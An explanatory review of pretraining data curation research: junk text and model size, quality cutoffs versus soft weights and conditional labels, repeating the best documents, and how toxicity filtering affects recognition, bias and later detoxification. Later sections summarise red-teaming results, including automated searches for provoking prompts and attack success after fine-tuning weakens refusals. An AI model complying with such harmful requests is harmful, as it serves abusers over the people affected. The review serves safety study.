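If raw web text is useful to a large model, it may be because the text isn't as bad as it looks. To find out how bad text can get before it does harm, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto added two kinds of junk to the pool. The first was random strings from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the second was extra web documents with their words shuffled, up to eight times the size of the pool.

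Both kinds of junk, random strings and shuffled documents, hurt the smallest model. With random strings, the damage shrank as models grew, and a small amount seemed to help slightly. Shuffled documents improved the larger models. At 330 million parameters, every mixture except the one with eight times as much junk beat the clean pool after about 11 billion training tokens. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" near "France", so the model can learn that the two are connected.

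In a mixture with twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text, the improvement vanished for the first word of a document. A model can recognise a shuffled page after a few words and adjust its predictions, but it has no preceding words to use when it predicts the first one.

### Why a large model can absorb junk

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto explain the role of size with a very simple model. It has several prediction tasks, some useful and some junk, and the inputs always show which task is which. The learner is a linear map of rank r, meaning that it can use at most r independent directions to turn inputs into outputs. They prove that its lowest possible average squared error is

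error = Σ σⱼ² (for all j above r) + noise

The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the strength of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. A learner of rank r captures only the r strongest patterns.

Suppose three tasks have unrelated outputs, so each task is one pattern. The two useful tasks have squared strengths of 5 and 2, and the junk task has 3. A learner of rank 2 learns the stronger useful task and the junk task, but not the weaker useful one. Filtering out the junk lets it learn both useful tasks. A learner of rank 3 learns all three, so filtering doesn't help it. A task's strength depends partly on how common it is, so junk that fills much of the crawl takes up capacity early.

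This argument explains why junk stops doing harm, but not why shuffled text would help. It also assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out repetition, and it treats the model as a linear map, which a transformer isn't.

A model can't set aside junk that looks exactly like good text, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen", as a separate task. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto show that in such cases a filter helps only if it rejects a larger share of wrong statements than of right ones. This follows from Bayes' rule in the same way as the change in topic shares. If 90% of the relevant documents are right, and a filter keeps 40% of those and 20% of the wrong ones, the share that is right rises to about 95%.

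They suspect that such errors are fairly rare. They had a language model check crawled documents against the correct answers in four exam subjects, and supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1. Most documents neither supported nor contradicted the answers, and the ratio could be lower in subjects where false claims are popular.

### The projected crossing point

Unfiltered text takes longer to overtake RefinedWeb when the pool is larger. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it did so after about one epoch of the 670-million-token pool, three of a 2-billion-token pool and ten of the 10-billion-token pool. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest pool.

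Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto used these crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens to beat training on RefinedWeb. Their two projections, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four epochs, both gave about 10³⁰ operations. By the standard rule for compute, the first implies a model with roughly 17 trillion parameters trained for about 40 epochs, and the second implies a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters.

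They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the crossing point is about 2,000 times higher. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The two projections agree well, but both use the same measurements, and the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the biggest pool tested and contains a higher share of duplicates than a small sample does. I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, but it suggests that quality filters will remain worthwhile for several more generations of models.

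The experiments used only dense models, which apply every parameter to every prediction. Many large models now activate only some of their parameters at a time, and Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto say that these may be more sensitive to bad data. The paper's main evidence is loss, though three question-answering benchmarks showed roughly the same trends with much more noise. The crawl dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text.

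The experiments that support dropping quality filters didn't test toxicity or safety. A large model may learn to keep insults separate from encyclopedia articles and predict both well. It would then have a low loss on clean text but could still produce the insults when a prompt calls for them. The case for dropping quality filters therefore doesn't extend to filters that remove text because the developer doesn't want the model to learn it.

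## Experiments comparing cutoffs, soft weights and labels

A developer who doesn't want a model to write insults can delete the pages that contain them, give those pages less weight in training, or label them. With the last two methods, the model still learns from the pages but can avoid writing like them. Training with such labels is called conditional training. A fair comparison of these methods has to use the same score for each, and few experiments do.

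### Toxicity, private details and untidy code

Korbak and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2023. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each, for three separate goals:

- To reduce toxicity, they scored each sentence by the negative of its toxicity probability, according to an open classifier called Detoxify.
- To protect privacy, they counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character.
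- To get tidier Python code, they counted violations of PEP 8, the language's style guide, per character of each line.

Their filter discarded documents whose average sentence score was too low. The researchers then trained on the remaining documents, repeating them until they reached 3.32 billion tokens. Exponential weighting, which the paper calls reward-weighted regression, kept every sentence but multiplied its contribution to the training objective by exp(s/β). Conditional training put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score reached a threshold. To generate text, the researchers gave the model the "good" marker and let it continue.

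They scored 4,096 samples from each model. They also estimated the KL divergence from GPT-3 to each model as a rough measure of general ability, assuming that a small model is better if it writes more like a large one.

The average toxicity of samples was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model with labels, about 13 times less. Labels also worked best for private details, while filtering worked best for code style and came second on the other two tasks. But for private details and code, filtering moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method did. Exponential weighting reduced unwanted text only slightly and still made the model much less capable.

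How much ability a model loses from filtering depends on how one measures ability. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model trained on filtered text was the only alternative to match the ordinarily trained model when it had 100 attempts at each problem. Korbak and colleagues warn that the comparison with GPT-3 favours models trained the way GPT-3 was.

Using labels from the start also worked better than adding them later. The privacy model's samples had an average score of 0.0013 (lower is better) with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half.

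### Why exponential weighting did so little

These results are weaker evidence against soft weights than they appear, because the weights in the toxicity experiment were very mild. The scores ranged from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so every weight was between 0.37 and 1. In any context, a toxic sentence could become at most 2.7 times less likely than under ordinary training. With β = 0.1, the limit would have been about 22,000 times.

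The experiment compared a mild tilt with a much stricter filter. The filter's published threshold corresponds to an average toxicity probability of 0.00078, 18 times lower than the average for the ordinary model's samples. Korbak and colleagues chose β based on sample toxicity and distance from GPT-3, so they may have tried smaller values and found them worse, but the paper's ablations cover only the threshold.

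For the other two tasks, β was 10. A 50-character sentence with one email address has a score of −0.02 and, by the published formula, a weight of 0.998, so training with such weights is almost the same as ordinary training.

Such mild weights also can't explain a large loss of ability. The paper's results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, suggest another cause. The table also includes advantage-weighted regression, a variant that subtracts the model's own estimate of the expected score before computing the weight. Batch size is the number of text sequences the model processes before each parameter update.

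| Method | Toxicity: GLUE average | Toxicity: batch size | Privacy: GLUE average | Privacy: batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 | 64 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 | 64 |
| Labels | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 | 64 |
| Exponential weighting | 58.2 | 1,024 | 70.1 | 64 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 1,024 | 72.7 | 64 |

Both weighting methods did badly on the toxicity task, where they used batches 16 times larger and so made a sixteenth as many updates to the model. Exponential weighting scored 58.2 on GLUE, not far above the 53.4 for a network with no pretraining. In the privacy task, where batches were the normal size, both methods were close to ordinary training. Korbak and colleagues had chosen each batch size by training loss, but the number of updates still seems a likelier cause of the poor GLUE scores than the weights. The experiment doesn't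 show how well a stronger exponential tilt would have worked.

### What labels add to a cutoff

In theory, conditional training and filtering aim at the same text. Suppose the labels apply to whole documents, with "good" for those that reach the threshold. Let g be the distribution of rejected documents and m the model. The average training objective is then

Z · Σ f(x) · ln m(x | good) + (1 − Z) · Σ g(x) · ln m(x | bad) + a term for the frequency of each label

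The first part is the filter's objective, so a perfect model given the "good" label produces exactly the filtered distribution f. In his thesis, Korbak describes the method as imitating internet text conditioned on its scores.

A model trained with labels learns the distributions of both good and rejected documents in one network, so grammar and facts from the rejected documents can improve its predictions for good ones. Filtering discards that information, and if text is limited, the model has to train repeatedly on what remains. This may explain why the models with labels stayed close to ordinary training on GLUE and slightly exceeded it on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

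Some of the advantage may have come from the size of the labelled units. If a long page contained one insult, conditional training could mark that sentence as bad and the rest as good, while the filter had to keep or discard the whole page. Korbak and colleagues found that labels on sentences worked substantially better than labels on larger units. They didn't test a filter that deletes individual sentences, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from learning from bad text and how much from labelling smaller units.

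Labels also have drawbacks. The model has still learned to write bad text and needs the right marker to avoid it. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, each round found prompts that provoked worse output, whichever training method they had used. Models trained with labels or filtering were generally the most resistant. For toxicity, though, the most resistant models were those trained with unlikelihood training, which directly penalises the model for predicting bad sentences.

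### Sampling by quality rating

In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of soft weighting for general quality. They asked GPT-3.5 to pick the better text in 250,000 pairs for each of four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They trained a model on these answers to give each text a numerical rating, then used it to rate a corpus of 260 billion tokens.

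For each criterion, they selected 30 billion tokens in two main ways. One took the highest-rated documents. The other drew documents at random with probabilities proportional to exp(s/β), never using any document twice. They rescaled the ratings to have a standard deviation of 1, and their main results use β = 2. Both methods kept the corpus's original proportions of sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub. Models with 1.3 billion parameters then trained on each selection once:

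| Rating | Perplexity, top documents | Perplexity, sampled | Average of 10 tests, top documents | Average of 10 tests, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 10.53 | 8.90 | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 10.56 | 8.91 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 10.59 | 8.91 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 11.54 | 8.93 | 43.9 | 46.0 |

With random selection, perplexity on held-out text from the same corpus was 8.96 and the average test score was 44.9. Sampling was therefore at least as good as random selection on both measures with all four ratings, while taking the top documents made perplexity much worse. (Wettig and colleagues corrected the results for top documents after the first version of the paper, so older accounts may give different numbers.)

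When documents were scored for educational value, taking the top documents and sampling gave the same average test score. Taking the top documents gave better reading comprehension (54.7 against 53.3), while sampling gave better common sense (56.3 against 54.9) and world knowledge (15.7 against 14.4). The model trained on sampled documents beat random selection on all ten tests and did about as well overall as a model trained on 50% more random text. Taking the top documents always gave a lower score than random selection on at least one test.

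Sampling softened the edge of the cutoff, but it also selected far less strictly. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the top documents average 1.69 standard deviations above the corpus mean, and the sampled ones only about 0.46. Nearly a third of the sampled text has a below-average rating. Drawing 30 billion tokens at random from the top 72% of the corpus would give about the same average rating. The results show that gentle selection with these ratings was safer than strict selection. Without a looser cutoff for comparison, they don't show whether exponential weights are better than a cutoff of similar strength.

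The difference in strength also affects which subjects remain. Wettig and colleagues applied their ratings to the website collection from *AboutMe* and sampled 10% of its pages. When they sampled by educational value, they kept 16% of pages about research and universities and 6% of pages about women's fashion. When they took the top documents instead, such differences were far larger for every kind of group they examined.

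A soft method can also be worse than no selection. When Wettig and colleagues used importance sampling with Wikipedia as the reference set, perplexity rose to 10.67 and the average test score fell to 42.9. With books as the reference set, perplexity was 11.00 and the average score was 43.8. Both perplexities are close to those for top documents, so the weights probably concentrated the training text almost as much as a strict cutoff would.

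*SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison for duplicated text. It gave common, predictable text less weight instead of deleting near copies, and the least common text had ten times the weight of the most common. After 40 billion training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 38.6 on 12 tests, compared with 37.4 after ordinary deletion of duplicates and 36.8 with neither method. The better result may have come from the score rather than the weighting, because the weights depended on how predictable the words were, while deletion depended on overlap between documents.

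### Extra copies of the best documents

Wettig and colleagues used no document twice, but developers who need trillions of tokens often have to repeat text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues compared a flat cutoff with a rule that repeats only the best documents. In their example, a developer wants 250 billion training tokens from a pool of 1 trillion, and the flat cutoff takes the top quarter once. They report better results from taking several copies of the top 5%, then one copy of each next-best document until the total reaches 250 billion. With three copies, for instance, the top 5% would supply 150 billion tokens and the next 10% the other 100 billion. The model would then see 150 billion distinct tokens, compared with 250 billion under the flat cutoff.

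The final recipe uses a smooth curve to set the number of copies of each document from its quality percentile. In one published example, documents in the bottom 40% get none, and the number rises to seven for the top 5%. The area under the curve is the average number of copies, so an area of 2 produces twice as many training tokens as the pool contains. Each of 24 topics has its own curve. The topic's planned share of the training text and the total length of the run determine the area. Ettinger and colleagues chose the maximum of seven copies by experiment. A computer then searches for a curve that fits these constraints.

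A rising curve makes sense if a document loses some of its value each time the model reads it again. A fixed number of training tokens is then most useful when the last copy of every document is worth about the same, so poor documents get no copies, adequate ones get one, and the best get several. By the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to repeated text, a seventh reading is worth about 69% of a first reading. Seven copies are therefore worthwhile if the document is at least 1.4 times as useful as the weakest one in the training set. That is a fairly modest requirement, but the formula comes from repeating whole corpora and may not hold when only a small part of one is repeated.

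The cap on copies matters because repeating a very small set of excellent documents can stop helping. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compares repeating the highest-rated text with accepting more lower-rated text. When the top 1% contained only 26 million tokens, loosening the filter consistently worked better. With ten times as much data, little repetition was needed, and text between the 95th and 99th percentiles remained the best choice for all 30 billion tokens of training. When the pools were the same size and repeated equally often, higher-rated text always led to lower loss, so the rating was informative and the top 1% was just too small.

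Weighted sampling can unintentionally repeat a lot of text. *InfoLaw* (2026) studies this by dividing a corpus into six quality groups, the best of which holds 5% of the text. If the training set is as large as the corpus and this group supplies 20% of it, each of the group's documents appears four times. *InfoLaw* finds that the usual formulas for predicting loss from compute work well only without repetition, so a small test with little repetition may not predict well how a weighted mix will perform at full scale.

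*CuraWeb* reports results in the same direction as Olmo 3's, but in less detail. Replacing quality-weighted sampling with uniform sampling visibly reduced performance. The filter was the same in both cases, so this directly compares equal and unequal weights for documents that passed. Reflection AI also repeated some datasets many times in its final run, partly to train the model again on selected valuable text. In that run, 5.5 trillion distinct tokens of English web text supplied 8.3 trillion training tokens.

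### A comparison from robotics

*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) tested a cutoff, weights and labels on the same scores in robotics. Vision-language-action (VLA) models control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The models in this study learned from 5,000 demonstrations in which people operated a simulated robot arm, sometimes hesitating or taking detours. The score measured how steadily the arm progressed towards its goal.

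The filter kept the best half of the data and repeated it to match the length of ordinary training. The weights were exponential, with β = 0.1 and a cap of 2, so an action that made good progress counted at most twice as much as one that made none. For the labels, the researchers added quality grades from 1 to 5 to the written instructions and asked for grade 5 when testing the robot. Each method had four versions, combining two definitions of progress with scores for either short stretches of movement or whole demonstrations.

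No method won with all three models. For one model, called π0.5, labels and weights did about equally well and better than filtering. SmolVLA did best with labels. For X-VLA, filtering beat labels in all four versions. Labels on whole demonstrations, with the better measure of progress, improved the success rate of every model in the main runs, but repeated runs varied widely:

| Model | Success, ordinary training | Success, labels | Average relative gain from labels over three runs (standard deviation) |
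|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 4% (6) |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 23% (45) |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 6% (5) |

In tests on a real robot arm, labels raised the success rate from 31.7% to 32.5%, a difference of two successes in 240 attempts.

As in *QuRating*, the comparison included random selection, in this case a filter that kept a random half of the data. With the better measure of progress, the score-based filter beat random selection by 1 to 6 percentage points for the two models tested. With the other measure, one version of the filter did 3 points worse than random selection for X-VLA. The definition of the score could therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

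They also found that labels worked better when kept during fine-tuning, the later training on specific tasks. On average, models that kept seeing the grade-5 label did better than models that stopped seeing labels after pretraining, even when the final test didn't use labels. Language models also go through further training before release, so a developer who labels pretraining text may have to plan for labels in that training too.

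These results are weak evidence about text, because robot demonstrations are very different from web pages and the models had already trained on other data. But the spread between runs is a reason for caution about the language-model comparisons, most of which use only one run per setting.

### Conditions that favour each method

How strong soft weights should be depends on what the developer wants. In the toxicity experiment, the largest possible ratio between two weights was 2.7, which did little to stop a model from writing insults. In *QuRating*, a document one standard deviation above average also had 2.7 times the weight of a document one standard deviation below, and this was enough to improve a general corpus. A developer can calculate such ratios before training to check whether the weights are strong enough. If the developer wants almost none of some kind of text, the weights have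 to be so strong that a cutoff is simpler.

A cutoff is also a good choice when the score is reliable and there is enough good text to use each document once. The selected text then has the highest possible average score. In *QuRating*, taking the top documents by educational value did as well as sampling on average test scores. However, the model will be worse at predicting ordinary web text.

Mild weights are safer than strict selection when the score may be unreliable. Models trained on text strictly selected for writing style or required expertise scored 1.5 and 1.0 points lower, respectively, than models trained on randomly selected text, while mild sampling with the same ratings did no harm. A loose cutoff might also avoid this harm, and that would be easy to test.

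When good text is scarce, the best-supported approach combines a cutoff with unequal weights. It discards the worst documents, uses most of the others once, and repeats the best a limited number of times. If there are very few of the best documents, loosening the filter is better than repeating them dozens of times.

Labels are most useful when unwanted text contains useful information. A rude forum post about engine repair may explain the repair correctly, and badly formatted code may still run. Labels let a model learn from both without imitating their faults. They make less sense for gibberish, which contains little to learn, and they are unsuitable for instructions on making a weapon, because the developer doesn't want the model to have that knowledge at all. The evidence for labels in language models comes mainly from very small models. Nobody has yet compared labels with a sentence-level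 filter and a suitably strong exponential tilt in the same large experiment.

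## What models understand after toxic text is removed

Developers filter out toxic text so that a model will write less abuse. Filtering may also affect how well the model recognises abuse and how well it predicts harmless text by or about the people abusers target. For example, a forum moderator needs a model that recognises insults, and a gay user needs one that can continue an ordinary sentence about his husband. A single "toxicity" figure usually measures only what the model writes.

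Researchers measure how toxic a model's output is by having it continue a set of prompts and scoring the continuations with a toxicity classifier. To test whether the model can recognize toxic text, they ask it to judge examples or train a small classifier on its internal activity. They also measure the model's loss on harmless text.

### The first filtering experiments

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4. They scored each document with Perspective API, from 0 to 1, and removed those above a threshold. Each model then wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5, and the loss on C4 documents that scored below 0.1 or at least 0.5:

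| Removed if score is above | Documents kept | Toxic continuation, toxic prompts | Toxic continuation, harmless prompts | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter made toxic output much rarer and barely changed the loss on harmless text. The strictest filter left the model only about as good at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The model's ability to recognize toxic text fell less. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity had an F1 score of 0.78 without filtering and 0.73 after the strictest filter.

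Checking the output worked better than any of these training filters. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations of each prompt with the unfiltered model and used a separate classifier to pick an acceptable one. The rate of toxic continuations fell to 31% for toxic prompts and 5% for harmless ones, but the method requires extra computation whenever the model generates text.

Filtering also raised the model's loss more on text by or about some groups than others. Without filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414). Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than those about European Americans but had the largest increase of any ethnic group tested. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English, which already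 had a higher loss without filtering, than for tweets in White-aligned English. A smaller corpus could explain a general rise in loss, but probably not these differences between groups.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. One method of steering its output made perplexity 2.1 times higher on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 times higher on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The detoxified models also strayed from the topic more often when prompts were in African American English. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled comments that all their methods rely on, because annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions the minorities it targets. They tested further training and changes at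 generation time, not a filtered pretraining corpus, so their results support those of Welbl and colleagues only indirectly.

A filter can also introduce a large bias while barely raising the loss. Suppose a filter on a model's output accepts every passage about actors but only one in 100 about actresses. The filtered model then writes about actresses 100 times less often relative to actors. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a document of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. With ε = 0.01 and a passage of 100 tokens, that is only 0.046 nats per token. A small gap in loss between groups therefore doesn't rule out bias, though a large gap is evidence of it.

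### Five cutoffs and an inverse filter

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested a wider range of cutoffs on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of abuse. The results for C4 are percentage changes from the unfiltered model, averaged over several tests:

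| Documents removed | Share of data kept | Toxic output | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

Stricter filters reduced both toxic output and the ability to recognize toxic text, so a developer who wants little toxic output and good recognition faces a trade-off. With the cutoff at 0.5, however, toxic output fell by about a third and recognition by less than 2%. Recognition dropped more at 0.3, mostly on two test sets of examples that people had written to fool classifiers. Scores on those fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, while scores on the other two tests changed by less than two points.

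The smallest changes in recognition are hard to interpret because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4 that differ by 1.9 points on one test, although their averages nearly agree. The steady decline is more convincing, particularly since it also appeared on another corpus, The Pile.

Having less training text doesn't explain the decline well, because a quality filter that removed 54% of C4 raised recognition by 1.8%. The filter also raised toxic output by 9.6%. Documents with high toxicity scores tended to have high quality scores too, partly because books contain strong language, so a quality filter can make such language more common.

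For other abilities, the amount of text may matter more. After the strictest toxicity filter, accuracy on ordinary question-answering tests fell by 2.7%, and Longpre and colleagues suggest the smaller corpus could be the reason. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes a control for corpus size, using a much smaller corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences slightly reduced performance, as did removing the same number of harmless ones, but only removing the toxic ones clearly reduced the model's bias. This is compatible with the uneven losses of 2021, because a model can express fewer prejudices about a group and still be worse at predicting what its members write.

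The thresholds aren't comparable between experiments. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4 with a cutoff of 0.5, yet Welbl and colleagues report that 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without its obscene-word filter, which may account for most of the difference.

### The same classifier as filter and judge

Both experiments used Perspective API to filter the corpus and to score the models' output. Using the same classifier for both can make a filter look better than it is. If the classifier misses veiled insults, they stay in the corpus, the model learns to write them, and the classifier misses them again in the output. If it wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people, the filtered model writes fewer of them and its toxicity score falls.

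Welbl and colleagues checked the scores against ratings from at least three annotators per sample, which confirmed that the filters reduced toxicity. But among continuations with very high automatic scores, annotators judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap was wider for the more heavily detoxified models. Of the strictest filter's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

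The classifier also gave a misleading comparison of dialects. By its scores, the strictly filtered model produced at least one toxic continuation 22% of the time when prompted with tweets in African American English, compared with 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, with standard errors about as large as the scores, so their ratings provided no evidence that African American English prompts led to more abuse.

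### Adding toxic text on purpose

Few people use a model straight after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether pretraining a model on more abusive text makes it easier to correct later. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up between 5% and 25% of the data, and they trained two models on each mixture.

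Li and colleagues hypothesize that concepts share directions in a network's internal activity because the network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A rare concept may overlap heavily with unrelated ones, and pushing the model away from it then also disturbs the others. The team measured this overlap in tiny models trained on artificial sequences, using the largest absolute cosine between one pattern's direction and any other's. The overlap of a rare pattern fell as they added examples of it.

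To look for the same effect in the larger models, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read internal activity, to separate toxic from harmless sentences. They fitted one to each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. With 25% 4chan data, average accuracy was higher by only about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), but more heads had especially high accuracy. Those heads matter most for steering, a method that shifts the activity of selected heads while the model writes. The next table compares no 4chan data with 10%. The two tests, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), supply the prompts, and toxicity runs from 0 to 100:

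| Correction | No 4chan: ToxiGen | No 4chan: RTP | No 4chan: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
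| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it before correction, but less toxic after every correction. Part of its advantage with steering comes from comparing the models at equal steering strengths, because the same strength did more damage to the 4chan model's general predictions. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives a similar loss to strong steering of the other model. Compared at those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues had also trained their probes on ToxiGen, which may help explain why the results differ between the two tests.

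Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, provides stronger evidence. The losses were almost equal, and the 4chan model's toxicity on RTP was less than half as high. This training is also closer to what developers do before release. Fine-tuning on example answers gave the 4chan model only a small advantage, so the benefit depends on the kind of correction.

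All the mixtures contained the same amount of C4, so the models with 4chan data were also trained on more text in total. No model was trained on the same amount of polite forum posts instead, so some of the improvement could come from the extra text or from training on conversation. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users could also run the more toxic version by leaving out the steering.

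### Toxic text as context only

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested whether exposure to a forum's subjects and style is enough to improve a model's recognition of toxic text. They took a model with 1 billion parameters near the end of pretraining on a corpus filtered for toxicity, and replaced about 5% of its last 4 billion training tokens with Reddit documents that had failed the filter. One version trained on the full documents, and another only on their harmless sentences. Training on the harmless sentences didn't improve recognition, so exposure to Reddit's subjects and style wasn't enough.

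In a further version, Wang and colleagues set the training reward to zero for tokens in possibly or definitely toxic sentences, but left those sentences visible as context for later tokens. If an insult precedes a calm reply, the model learns to use the insult to predict the reply but isn't trained to write the insult itself.

This version recognised toxic comments better than the one trained on everything in the documents, without the increase in toxic output. Instruction tuning improved recognition in every model but did not change their ranking. The method also provides examples of how text continues after an insult, which a document filter leaves out. However, it needs accurate labels within documents and is more complicated than deleting a page.

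### Rewriting and labelling harmful pages

Developers can also rewrite a page to keep its subject but change how that subject is treated. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a language model rewrote 4chan messages, which brought their Perspective API toxicity scores below those of conversations the same model had written from scratch. These low scores don't show, however, that the rewritten messages kept their useful information.

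Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested rewriting in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave web pages harmfulness ratings from 0 (safest) to 5. After pretraining, all models received instruction tuning that included refusals, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics, because such harmless training is known to weaken refusals. The researchers then measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled:

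| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered for safety | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals based on pages rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education texts | 20.0% |
| Adding harmfulness labels and using them during generation | 8.4% |

The rewritten pages explain why something is dangerous or hurtful. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The labels are special tokens scattered through harmful pages, and during generation the software drops candidate continuations that are likely to lead to such a token. These tokens worked better when training included them early, as did the good and bad markers that Korbak and colleagues used against toxic sentences. Adding the tokens only in instruction tuning left attack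 success at about 30%.

Attack success measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, not how toxic its language is, so a polite phishing email counts as a successful attack. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is therefore evidence that strict filtering weakened refusals, not that it made the model ruder. The rise is also small compared with the effect of the added material, and all models had attack success near zero before the mathematics training.

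*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) followed up with the same datasets and model size. It compared models that got the rewritten pages and refusals from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. With ordinary sampling, the models trained only on safe pages were the least safe right after pretraining, and those that got the added material after 20% or 60% were the safest. This supports adding explanations and refusals, but it doesn't independently replicate the comparison between filtered and unfiltered pages, because all four schedules used either safe pages or specially prepared material.

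### Whether a model has to see abuse to avoid it

The argument for keeping toxic text depends on two assumptions, that models recognise abuse better after seeing it in training and that recognising abuse helps them avoid producing it. Experiments by Longpre et al. and Wang et al. support the first assumption, although even strictly filtered models recognised most ordinary abuse once they had labelled examples.

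A model can recognize harmful content and still produce it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examines three coding models after harmful fine-tuning. Probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), yet the models complied with most of the harmful ones. Sam and colleagues found that starting the interventions earlier made harmful and safe text easier to separate inside the model, but the earliest start didn't produce the safest models with ordinary sampling. It did when the software used the harmfulness labels during generation, so a model's internal distinction between harmful and safe text helps most when the generation process uses it.

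A filter doesn't make abuse impossible either, since a model can combine harmless parts into something harmful. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports this for image generators, which produced unsafe pictures even when their training sets contained no image that the filter labelled unsafe. Fine-tuning them later on only safe images made unsafe output more common. Text may differ from images here, but a filtered language model also learns the ordinary words that people combine into insults.

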